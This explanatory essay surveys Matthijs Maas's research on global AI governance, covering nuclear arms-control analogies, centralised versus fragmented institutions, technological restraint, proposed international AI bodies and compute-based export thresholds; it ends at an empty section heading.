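# Matthijs Maas on AI governance and global institutions

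## Nuclear lessons for military AI and the question of one world body, 2018–2022

Matthijs Maas is a legal scholar who studies how states could govern artificial intelligence (AI) together, and how AI changes the international law they would use. He holds a doctorate in law from the University of Copenhagen, where he submitted his dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, in September 2020. He then joined the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that researches threats to humanity's survival. He later headed AI research at the Legal Priorities Project and is now a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), according to his staff pages at CSER (*Matthijs Maas*) and LawAI (*Dr Matthijs M. Maas*).

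Maas came to the subject through nuclear weapons. In an interview with CSER, he recalled that as a master's student around 2013 he read Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, a history of near-accidents in American nuclear forces during the Cold War. The book persuaded him that even highly skilled operators may not make accidents rare enough when a single one could be catastrophic. In 2016 he gave a student talk at a CSER conference on what nuclear non-proliferation could teach people who want to limit military AI, and in 2019 he published an article on the same question.

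### How states bind themselves

A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it under international law, and many treaties let a member leave after giving notice. States also make non-binding agreements, which carry political weight but no legal duty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives two examples for military AI: the understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, and a Political Declaration on responsible military use that sixty countries have endorsed. A regime is the wider set of rules, norms and bodies through which states govern one issue. The nuclear non-proliferation regime includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), export controls, and a shared expectation that new states will not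 build nuclear weapons.

No authority above states can make them keep a promise. A government may gain most when its rivals hold back and it does not, and since it knows its rivals face the same temptation, it wants proof that they are complying, which is hard to agree on. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. The number mattered because seismographs could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The treaty that the two governments signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

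In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% have no oversight at all, not even a procedure for raising complaints. States concluded 17 agreements with independent inspection in the 1990s, more than in any other decade, but none in the 2000s. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

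### Three lessons from nuclear weapons

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Maas argued against the common fatalistic view that an AI arms race is inevitable and that states will ignore any rule that cuts against their interests. People once said much the same about nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Maas wrote that states had undertaken or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

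Maas argues that norms, once states build them into institutions, can slow or counter the spread of a weapon. The NPT made building a bomb, previously a national achievement, a breach of a promise. It gave opponents of the bomb inside each government an argument, and it gave neighbouring states some assurance that they would not be alone in abstaining. How much of the record this explains is open to dispute, because several of the states that stopped had an American security guarantee and others faced sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. The history refutes the claim that proliferation is inevitable, which is all Maas needs for a first step, but it does not isolate the effect of norms.

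For AI, the lesson would be to settle which military uses are unacceptable before armed forces depend on them. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses Maas's article and agrees that the kind of norm-building that produced the nuclear taboo could also stigmatise dangerous AI practices. The comparison is weakest on physical controls, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. McNamara observes that AI may be expensive to develop, but much of it will then be fairly easy to replicate or adapt. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* adds that private firms lead in AI, that the science is far more public than nuclear science was, and that AI is already used across the economy.

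These differences affect both whether states would want a limit and whether they could check compliance with it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence (2023)* ties the desirability of arms control to a weapon's perceived military value, weighed against its perceived horribleness. AI as a whole has great military value and no single horror associated with it. The lesson about norms applies best to particular uses that do evoke a specific horror, such as letting software decide on a nuclear launch.

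Maas's next lesson concerns epistemic communities, networks of experts whose recognised knowledge lets them shape policy on an issue. His example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. American scientists and strategists had developed the counterintuitive idea that missile defences would make both sides less safe, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to overcome the defences. The US government adopted this idea as its basis for negotiating with Moscow. The experts were split into several factions, but these agreed on enough to prevail over their rivals, which suggests that AI experts could also shape policy despite their disagreements. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, which shows that an expert community can help bring about an agreement without being able to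 preserve it.

AI researchers have tried to play the same role. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. Other contractors continued the work. Private development weakens the analogy most here, because engineers who refuse can deprive a government of one supplier but not of the technology. McNamara also notes that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes did. He still credits experts with helping to move the Biden administration from voluntary guidelines to binding rules in an October 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

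The last lesson is a warning about normal accidents, which are failures to be expected in a complex, tightly coupled system, however carefully people run it. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory after the Three Mile Island reactor meltdown. A system is complex if its parts interact in ways the operators cannot see or fully understand, and tightly coupled if there is no slack between the parts, so that a fault in one passes straight to the next. Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces, where warning satellites, bombers on airborne alert and command posts were so closely linked that small technical faults or operator errors could grow into major false alarms.

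Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems fit the description even better than reactors or aircraft do. Machine learning systems are opaque, so after a failure it may be unclear whether a sensor, the training data or an attacker caused it. They can also act faster than a person can intervene. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because each adds parts that can fail unnoticed, and operators who trust the safeguards take more risks. Competition makes these problems worse, because armies work with messy data, opponents try to deceive the system, and whoever slows down to check may lose. At the extreme, two automated forces could start a "flash war" by reacting to each other, as trading algorithms have set off sudden market crashes.

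This reasoning bears directly on the diplomatic debate over autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". Maas calls such assurances largely inadequate. His example is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Gulf War. Faulty identification equipment marked the planes as hostile, and the operators who nominally made the decision approved it out of habit. Maas allows exceptions where decisions take effect slowly, as in criminal sentencing, because a person has time to catch mistakes, and in medicine or transport, because everyone involved wants the system to be safe and has reason to share what went wrong.

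One objection is that the theory predicts accidents but not how many. Nuclear forces have had many false alarms but no accidental war. Sagan attributes this largely to luck, while others would credit the safeguards, and the record is not enough to show which is right. The narrower point about human approval has held up better. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, where Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. Wan and colleagues, relying on a Military Times investigation, say the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven Smart System, a descendant of the project that Google left. The data still classed the school as a military compound, and the people in the chain deferred to it. This was the failure of human control that Maas had described in the Patriot case, though not a cascade of the kind Perrow described.

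### One body or many

If states want rules for AI, they must decide who makes and oversees them. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United States blocked it at the G7 the following year, and talks moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. While those talks were under way, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) wrote *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, whichَ draws on the history of other regimes to examine that question. By centralisation they mean the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), is near the centralised end of the range. Environmental policy is near the decentralised end because it is governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping regimes and institutions that govern one issue with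 no single body on top.

One argument for a single body is its political power. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without a central body, regimes can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, long encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, although they are potent greenhouse gases. A later amendment, agreed at Kigali, resolved the contradiction.

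A single body is also cheaper to take part in. Hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings, reports and secretariat, strain the budgets of poorer states. Civil society groups that try to follow AI talks on several continents face the same strain. Companies can afford to attend, and if their critics cannot, industry is more likely to capture the process.

A large international regime, however, takes a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which opened in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. Negotiations over a new technology tend to be slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest and when firms know more than governments, and both conditions hold for AI. Once built, a central body may be brittle. Lobbyists can focus on one target, as critics alleged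 they did with the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and old procedures are hard to reform, as the International Labour Organization found in the 1990s. A regime complex fails in the same way only if all its parts fail at once.

There is also a trade-off between breadth and depth, because fewer states will join a treaty with stricter commitments. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept legal obligations few so that an American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later withdrew. The countries that lead in AI are among those least willing to accept limits on it. Cihon and colleagues therefore see some merit in splitting AI governance into separate treaties, so that a reluctant country can sign one without signing all.

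Forum shopping, or taking an issue to whichever venue suits one's interests, can do harm or good. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer ones. But campaigners against landmines also changed venue when talks stalled, and they got the Ottawa Treaty. Sponsors of the cluster munitions ban did the same. Wan and colleagues write that these sponsors set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no state held a veto, and won 111 signatures, though not those of the United States, Russia or China. They recommend the same route for autonomous weapons.

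The other is coordination. A central body can align policies by design, but scattered institutions sometimes align their policies on their own, and they can try out different ones along the way. The WTO grew out of a tangle of earlier trade agreements, though this took decades, which is a long time given how fast AI develops.

Cihon and colleagues do not take a side. They conclude that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that a badly designed one that states cannot get rid of would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expect fragmentation to persist for the time being, so they propose monitoring it. Surveys of practitioners, network analysis and automated comparison of documents would show whether the rules of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies try to complement each other, and whether anyone fills the gaps.

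Their method is limited because each consideration rests on one or two cases that the authors picked, and they do not estimate how often large institutions turn brittle or scattered ones converge. In December 2019, two months before the paper appeared, the appeals court of their showcase, the WTO, also lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new judges. The authors concede that the real problem may be geopolitical, since the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American backing and may simply have formalised existing power.

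After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for a central agency, modelled on the IAEA, to regulate the most general AI models. The IAEA is an attractive model because it has rights of access and can check what states declare. Maas later reviewed such proposals and sorted them into seven institutional models.

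Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, reject the idea as premature. They argue that AI changes too quickly and has too many uses for any one government or body to keep up. They prefer a network of many forums, modeled on the internet, which has no central governing body and routes traffic around failed connections. In their view, overlap between forums creates natural experiments in which some efforts succeed and others fail. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, had already predicted that a regime complex would emerge whether or not anyone designed one.

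Events have borne out that prediction. The OECD, UNESCO, the G7, the Council of Europe, a group of national safety institutes and a UN scientific panel all have a role in AI governance. The internet analogy does not settle whether this is a good outcome. Kerry and colleagues count the overlap as useful redundancy, while Cihon and colleagues count it as a burden on poorer states. A failed experiment in controlling autonomous weapons may also do more harm than one in email standards. Kerry and colleagues themselves write that limits on military AI depend on Washington and Beijing, because no broader consensus is possible without them. Neither a network nor an agency removes that obstacle. The case for a single body is therefore strongest for a narrow set of dangerous capabilities on which the two governments already agree, with the rest left to many forums. Maas returned to the regime complex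 in his 2025 book.

### Technologies that states left alone

At CSER, Maas also studied a more drastic option, restraint, which he defines in *Paths Untaken* as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. He has gathered about 160 candidate cases of restraint, delay or abandonment, and says many of them need much more analysis.

"Death dust" is radioactive material that an army would scatter over a battlefield or a city without a nuclear explosion. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all took an interest in such weapons but gave them up, although an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. The case challenges the view that states always build the weapons they can, because it shows that rivals may choose not to, even during an arms race and with no law to stop them.

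However, it matters why the three governments gave up radiological weapons, and the Verfassungsblog essay admits that their reasons are hard to untangle. All three had nuclear weapons, which did more damage, and a redundant weapon is far easier to give up than a decisive one. Maas replies that historians are prone to the opposite error of concluding that a technology was never viable because it was never built. He adds that unbuilt weapons leave few traces, so any list of restraint cases will be too short. That is plausible, but even a long list cannot show how common restraint is without a matching list of the technologies that states built.

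Maas also finds that most of the features that made restraint easier in the past are weak or absent in AI. The technologies that states dropped often took a long time to develop with no profitable product along the way, belonged to a single institution, or repelled the public. Death dust, for example, had no commercial market. Maas therefore treats restraint as a backup strategy in case advanced AI cannot be made safe. He suggests that, besides using treaties, lawyers could influence how officials see the technology, change which agencies stand to gain from it, or redirect investment in the hardware it depends on.

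## Mapping the field and the institutions proposed for AI, 2022–2023

Restraint was one of many strategies under discussion in 2022, and people working on advanced AI disagreed about which to pursue. Some wanted new laws at once. Others wanted to help a careful company build advanced AI first, or to do more research before anyone acted. In *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance*, Maas (2022) traced the disagreement to differing and often unstated assumptions about how AI would develop, what governments could do about it, and how a given project was supposed to help.

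In late 2022 the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* also identified limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck. It asked 229 people who knew the field how humanity might get through the arrival of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) and how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, and received 107 responses. Such a survey shows which goals people favour, but Maas wanted to set out the reasoning behind their choices.

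### Fifteen perspectives

Maas planned to describe 15 strategic perspectives. Each is a loose set of views that includes its holders' assumptions about the technology and politics, their idea of success, the historical cases they rely on, and what they would do now. In the table, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can, and alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

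| Perspective | What its supporters would do |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | Do more research first, because nobody yet knows enough to act safely |
| Pivotal engineering | Align the first AGI in a single attempt, then take a decisive step against unsafe systems |
| Prosaic engineering | Improve safety methods on existing systems and spread them among developers |
| Partisan | Help one careful or well-intentioned developer to get there first |
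| Coalitional | Build advanced AI in a joint programme, to avoid a race and share the gains |
| Anticipatory | Pass rules now that are written for future transformative AI |
| Path-setting | Regulate present AI in ways that set good precedents |
| Adaptation-enabling | Keep new institutions flexible enough to change with the technology |
| Network-building | Train capable people who can advise decision-makers when the critical time comes |
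| Environment-shaping | Improve institutions, norms and cooperation in general |
| Containing | Coordinate to delay AGI or prevent it altogether |
| System-changing | Reform society fundamentally, since nothing else will work without that |
| Sceptical | Wait, because transformative AI is impossible or its effects too uncertain to shape |
| Prioritarian | Work on other threats to humanity's survival first |

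The fifteenth, "Perspective X", is a placeholder for whatever Maas had not thought of.

One reader of the series' introduction identified with ten of these and argued that people should pursue more or less all of them as opportunities arise. Maas agreed that they can be combined, and that a portfolio is probably better than a single consensus view while so much is uncertain. But some of the actions conflict. Anticipatory regulators would talk openly to politicians about AGI, which some network-builders and pivotal engineers would rather avoid. Open support for one developer makes a joint programme harder to negotiate. Maas thought the field could manage without agreeing on one plan, so long as its members did not seriously undermine each other.

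Maas said he weakly preferred a mix of research, flexible rules, good precedents and community-building. He would switch to anticipatory rules and pivotal engineering if AGI seemed very close and alignment had a reasonable chance of success, and to containment if alignment looked very unlikely to succeed. AI has advanced so fast since 2022 that these fallback positions now matter more than the mix he preferred. Maas never set out what evidence should trigger a switch. He agreed when a reader suggested adding this for each perspective, but after two posts he said the rest would probably become a long report.

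### Problems, options and proposals

In November 2023 Maas published *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that sorts research by what it contributes to a decision. Advanced AI governance is the study and shaping of the norms, laws and institutions that affect present and future highly capable AI. The review's three parts cover the problems such AI poses, the options for dealing with them, and the proposals people have made.

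The part on problems covers strategic parameters, the features of the world that determine which governance measures make sense. Technical parameters include how soon advanced AI will arrive, whether its abilities will grow gradually or in jumps, how it could cause a catastrophe, and how hard alignment is. Deployment parameters concern who will build it, including where talent is located, the supply of chips, and developers' attitudes. Governance parameters include public opinion, the laws that already apply, and AI's effects on the tools of government.

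Maas also draws lessons from history, some of which point in opposite directions. During the Cold War, the United States leaked the design of its electronic locks for nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union to make both arsenals safer. In the late 2000s, it wanted to help Pakistan secure its weapons but could not share the same technology, because American non-proliferation law forbade exporting it to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

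The part on options covers who could change the course of AI, and how. Maas lists key actors, from AI companies and the makers of chip-printing machines to courts, standards bodies and Hollywood. He then lists their levers, the tools each can use. For example, a company can delay a release, a chipmaker can keep track of its products, and a legislature can require permits. Last, he lists pathways, the ways other people can get an actor to use a lever. Employees who document their warnings, for example, make a company more cautious, because a court is then more likely to hold it liable. Another pathway is to build AI systems that follow the law, an idea Maas later applied to treaties.

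The last part covers theories of how research leads to change, rules of thumb for good regulation, and concrete proposals ranging from temporary pauses to new global institutions.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues consider requiring a government licence for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Their case starts from three technical claims: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the underlying files online within a week. A licence required only for release would come too late if a model leaked beforehand, so Anderljung and colleagues also discuss requiring one for development.

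The deployment parameters gave mixed support for licensing. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, so a regulator would have had few companies to watch. But Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $50 million model would cost about $500,000 to reproduce four years later, which far more developers could afford. Licensing could still slow the spread of a new ability, but it would have to cover more and more developers to keep that ability contained. Among the governance parameters, public support looked adequate, with 52% of Americans in one 2022 poll favouring advance approval for certain AI systems. It was less clear whether an agency could hire enough experts to judge the applications.

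Under options, Maas lists licensing as a lever for legislatures and operating licences among the levers of the chip industry. The pathways he lists include expert advice and advocacy. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation research institute, publicly called for a licensing regime.

Under the proposal, a licence to release a model would resemble the approval of a new drug, and a licence to develop one would resemble the American rules for experimental aircraft or for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that milder rules cannot control. They warn that early rules may become fixed before anyone understands the technology, burden safety research, and protect large companies from new competitors.

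Set out like this, an argument about licensing divides into smaller disagreements. One opponent may doubt that models will become dangerous, another may expect them to become too cheap to control, and a third may distrust the regulator. Research could help establish the facts on which the first two disagree with supporters, while the third might accept a licence from a better agency.

A licensing law must also define which models it covers. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (October 2023), a companion report that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, Maas argues that the right definition depends on its purpose. Engineers building AI need a technological definition, which describes its design or the route to it. Researchers studying its impact need a sociotechnical one, which includes the people who develop and use it. Regulators need one that a court can apply and that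 still fits their aim when the technology changes. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a high-performance computer by a fixed speed, and officials had to raise the threshold six times in a decade as ordinary machines caught up. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union developed a weapon that would enter space without completing an orbit. Maas generally prefers regulatory definitions based on capabilities or social effects, a view he developed in his 2025 book.

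The literature review has limits, most of which Maas states himself. It is a snapshot, it omits most unpublished work, and it covers more problems than concrete proposals. He guesses that it captures at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions. It also contains errors, partly because it covers so much. The review gives Intel 62% of the market for graphics processors and Nvidia 20%, which makes sense only if the figures include the chips built into ordinary laptops. Nvidia dominated the market for processors that train AI, so a reader using these figures to find the company with the most leverage would wrongly pick Intel.

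The larger gap is that Maas presents the proposals "without comparison or prioritization". A government can learn from the review that licensing, liability law and a pause are all available, and what each assumes, but not which would reduce risk most, which to try first, or whether adopting one would undermine another. The 2022 series was meant to address that last question, but the review leaves it open.

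### Seven kinds of institution

In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and José Jaime Villalobos looked more closely at proposals for new international bodies, finding 49 and sorting them into seven models by function. They set aside the question of whether one body should do everything, and they conceded that states now often prefer to extend existing rules and organisations rather than found new ones. Older bodies are worth studying closely because states that do found a new one tend to copy them, which saves effort and reduces uncertainty, as Maas explained in a talk, *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024).

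The usual precedent for an institution that builds scientific consensus on AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments without telling them what to do. The main objection is that AI lacks the science to support such a panel. Almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and 234 scientists drew on some 14,000 papers for one of its recent reports. Research on advanced AI is thinner, and companies hold much of the data.

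An institution for building **political consensus and norms** would follow the model of the yearly conference of countries in the UN climate convention, or of a smaller club such as the G7. A forum open to everyone may agree only on terms weak enough for every member to accept, while a club moves faster but provokes fights over membership. Such fights came to dominate the Nuclear Security Summits, a series of meetings on securing nuclear material, and made it harder to bring in other states.

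**Policy coordination.** The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and checks whether countries apply them. Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and co-authors propose an AI body that would certify countries in a similar way. To give governments a reason to take part, members would refuse imports from uncertified countries, or goods made with those countries' AI. Ho and colleagues suggest similar import restrictions for their version of this body. The standards could lag behind the technology because international bodies write them slowly.

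**Enforcement.** The most common proposals, those for an "IAEA for AI", belong here. AI has no material like uranium for inspectors to track, and critics also point out that the IAEA took a long time to become effective. It opened in 1957, took the lead on non-proliferation only after the treaty of 1968, and gained much stronger inspection powers in 1997. A forty-year delay would be too long for AI. Enforcement can begin with weaker measures, however. Ho and colleagues describe a range from self-reporting, through checks on national regulators, to inspections of large data centres. Inspections are the hardest of these to negotiate, but large data centres are easier to find than software.

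**Emergency response.** The precedent for this kind of institution is the Financial Stability Board, in which central bankers and finance ministries watch for risks to the financial system. Maas and Villalobos also suggest as a model the 1986 convention that obliges states to report nuclear accidents. They found few proposals and few published critiques, and they note that a warning may come too late once a dangerous system is in use. A warning would still help with incidents that build up over days, or that could recur in another country.

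CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has inspired many proposals for a joint AI research laboratory. Some would give the new laboratory a monopoly on the most dangerous work. Ho and colleagues worry that a joint safety project would draw researchers away from the companies whose models need safety work, and that those companies would be reluctant to share their models. Other critics point out that the Manhattan Project, CERN's wartime equivalent, had a single goal, while safety researchers disagree about theirs.

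**Distribution of benefits.** The usual example of an institution that distributes benefits is Gavi, a partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries. An AI version could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Access alone may also achieve little where electricity, training and local businesses are lacking. Proponents answer that access can be a bargaining tool, as it was in the nuclear regime, where countries that renounced nuclear weapons got help with civilian reactors.

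Ho and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describe similar functions and assign them to four bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, combining two models that Maas and Villalobos separate. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy AI and distribute it, and an AI Safety Project would do joint research. Ho and colleagues propose no separate body for political negotiation or emergencies.

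Ho and colleagues group functions that could support each other. They suggest, for instance, that access to the Collaborative's technology could reward countries that accept the Organization's rules. Maas and Villalobos's seven models make it easier to see which functions a state could accept separately, since a government that rejects inspections might still join a warning system. Neither paper shows that the institutions it describes would work. Maas and Villalobos found most proposals vague about design, and they left the effectiveness of the models to later research.

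### What exists at the end of 2026

The UN General Assembly created a body for the scientific function in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. Like the IPCC, the panel is meant to summarise evidence without prescribing policy. It is to report each year, and its mandate excludes military AI. The American opposition bears out a warning from Ho and colleagues that politics could hamper such a panel however good its science.

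Several international bodies already work on political norm-setting. The OECD adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019, followed by a non-binding UNESCO recommendation in 2021 and non-binding G7 guidelines in 2023. The resolution that created the UN panel also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Coordination is partial. ISO and IEC write technical standards, and national safety institutes compare their testing methods, but none of them certifies countries as ICAO does.

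The other four functions are mostly missing at the global level. The OECD collects reports of AI incidents but cannot declare an emergency. The safety institutes test models jointly, but this is far more limited than a shared laboratory like CERN, and programmes to share AI with poorer countries play a much smaller role than Gavi does in vaccines. On enforcement, the European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models, but only under its own law and for its own market. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of advanced chips or the machines that make them, but no international body oversees these limits on a key input. States have so far been most willing to create institutions that place few demands on them, whereas an inspectorate with access to data centres would be the most demanding of the proposed institutions.

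## The book's account of three kinds of change, 2025

Institutions for AI have to keep working while the technology changes, and AI may also change the law and politics they rest on. Maas first asked how AI would affect international law in *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019). His dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, also covered changes in how people use AI and in how states cooperate. He expanded it into a book of more than 600 pages, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), where he argues that many approaches to governing AI will prove too static unless they allow for all three kinds of change.

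### Choosing what to regulate

Some regulators address AI one application at a time, such as facial recognition or hiring software. Others start from a field of law, such as privacy, and ask how AI affects it. In *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021), Maas argued that both approaches keep regulators working separately from one another, and that they should also consider sociotechnical change, meaning changes that a technology makes possible in what people can do or how they relate to each other.

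The book divides AI into four levels, as *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) explains. Techniques are the algorithms and methods. Capabilities are the functions those techniques produce, and applications are the uses of those capabilities in a particular field. Impacts are the resulting changes in behaviour, social relations and power. Maas thinks the case for regulation comes from the impacts.

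In AI that finds security flaws in software, for example, the technique is a language model with extra training in programming, and the capability is spotting a flaw and writing code that exploits it. Its applications include checking a hospital's own network for flaws and breaking into that network. One impact is that hospitals become easier targets if they lack the staff to repair flaws quickly. A ban on the technique would also outlaw ordinary coding assistants. Criminal law already covers break-ins, so a ban on that application would add little.

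A badly targeted rule can also cover harmless behaviour. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on the book, Chesterman (2026) gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984. Read literally, it made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by prison.

Maas also distinguishes six kinds of problem, and the choice of legal tool depends on which of them a regulator faces. For AI that finds software flaws, they might look like this:

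| Kind of problem | What could happen | A suitable legal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical challenge | A company reads private messages while testing a network | Privacy and human rights law |
| Security threat | Criminals or hostile states attack hospitals | Criminal law, and limits on who may use the strongest models |
| Safety risk | A well-meant test shuts down a working system | Testing standards, and liability for the damage |
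| Structural change | Rival governments feel pressure to attack first | Agreements and crisis hotlines between states |
| Common benefit | Nobody pays to repair free software that everyone uses | Shared funding for repairs |
| Governance disruption | Investigators cannot tell whether a state, a gang or an unsupervised AI agent was responsible | New rules on evidence and responsibility |

Liability might make a careless tester more careful, but it would hardly deter a foreign intelligence service. An agreement between governments might restrain the intelligence service without affecting the tester. Chesterman reports that in 2026 worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to arrange government checks on frontier models before release, though the checks are voluntary and the benchmarks are classified. These checks respond to a security threat and do not help a hospital that has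 nobody to install repairs.

Rayón-Viña objects that this kind of analysis takes skilled staff and coordination between departments, which many public administrations lack. Maas suggests that expert communities could help officials with it, but she finds that he does not explain in detail who would build this capacity, pay for it or oversee it. The objection is strong for poorer states, and in richer ones the people with the right knowledge may work for the companies the state wants to regulate. An understaffed agency has a better chance of enforcing a short list of prohibited uses, although such a list is cruder than the six kinds of problem.

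A regulator must also decide when to act. Maas draws on the dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Rules are easy to introduce while a technology is young, but nobody yet knows which ones it needs. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. One response is to act early and make the rules easy to revise. The history of American computer exports shows how often revision may be necessary.

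### What supercomputers imply for an AI treaty

Chesterman writes that Maas is sceptical of bans on AI techniques, because most have both civilian and military uses or do not correspond to a particular harm. Maas prefers to focus on capabilities, but these are hard to measure before a model exists, so lawmakers often use computing power as a substitute. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

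The American supercomputer export controls, which officials had to revise six times, worked in a similar way. The Commerce Department measured speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and required a licence to export any machine above a set threshold. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book*, a post in his newsletter, Maas puts the threshold at 195 MTOPS in 1991 and 85,000 by 2001. It rose 436-fold, doubling about every 14 months.

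McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, date the original threshold to 1992. The Commerce Department raised it to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. South American and South-East Asian buyers could get machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS without a licence. For China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit was 2,000 for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) doubled the 10,000 limit, and seven months later its *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) raised it again, to 33,000. The later figures applied only to some countries, so the 436-fold rise did not happen under one continuous rule, but it shows how fast a fixed number went out of date.

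By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the original threshold for a supercomputer. The measure was also flawed because buyers could link several permitted machines into a cluster that did the work of a forbidden one, and a congressional committee found that users in China were doing so. As early as 1995, a study commissioned by the US government concluded that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls and recommended thresholds based on the military tasks a computer could perform. Ten years later, the countries that coordinate such controls agreed on a different measure of computing power.

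A compute threshold in an AI treaty would become outdated in the same way and be harder to update. American officials could change most of their limits by issuing a regulation, whereas treaty members usually have to negotiate an amendment and then ratify it at home. AI also creates a difficulty that supercomputers did not, because a single threshold cannot be adjusted for two opposing trends. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but better training methods let developers reach a dangerous capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower it.

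The treaty could deal with part of this by putting the number in an annex that a technical body reviews on a fixed schedule. Quick revision has precedents. The European Commission can change the figure in the AI Act, and members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on a listed chemical by a vote that binds them all without new ratification. An outdated number would also do less damage if crossing it only required a developer to have the model's capabilities tested. States would then have to agree on the tests and on who gets access to the model, which may be harder than agreeing on a number.

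No drafting technique can protect a threshold from a change of policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced models, but its successor declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. The US government has since allowed sales of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, write that these sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. A treaty that relied on scarce chips would work only while the governments controlling the supply wanted to keep them scarce.

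### How AI changes the law

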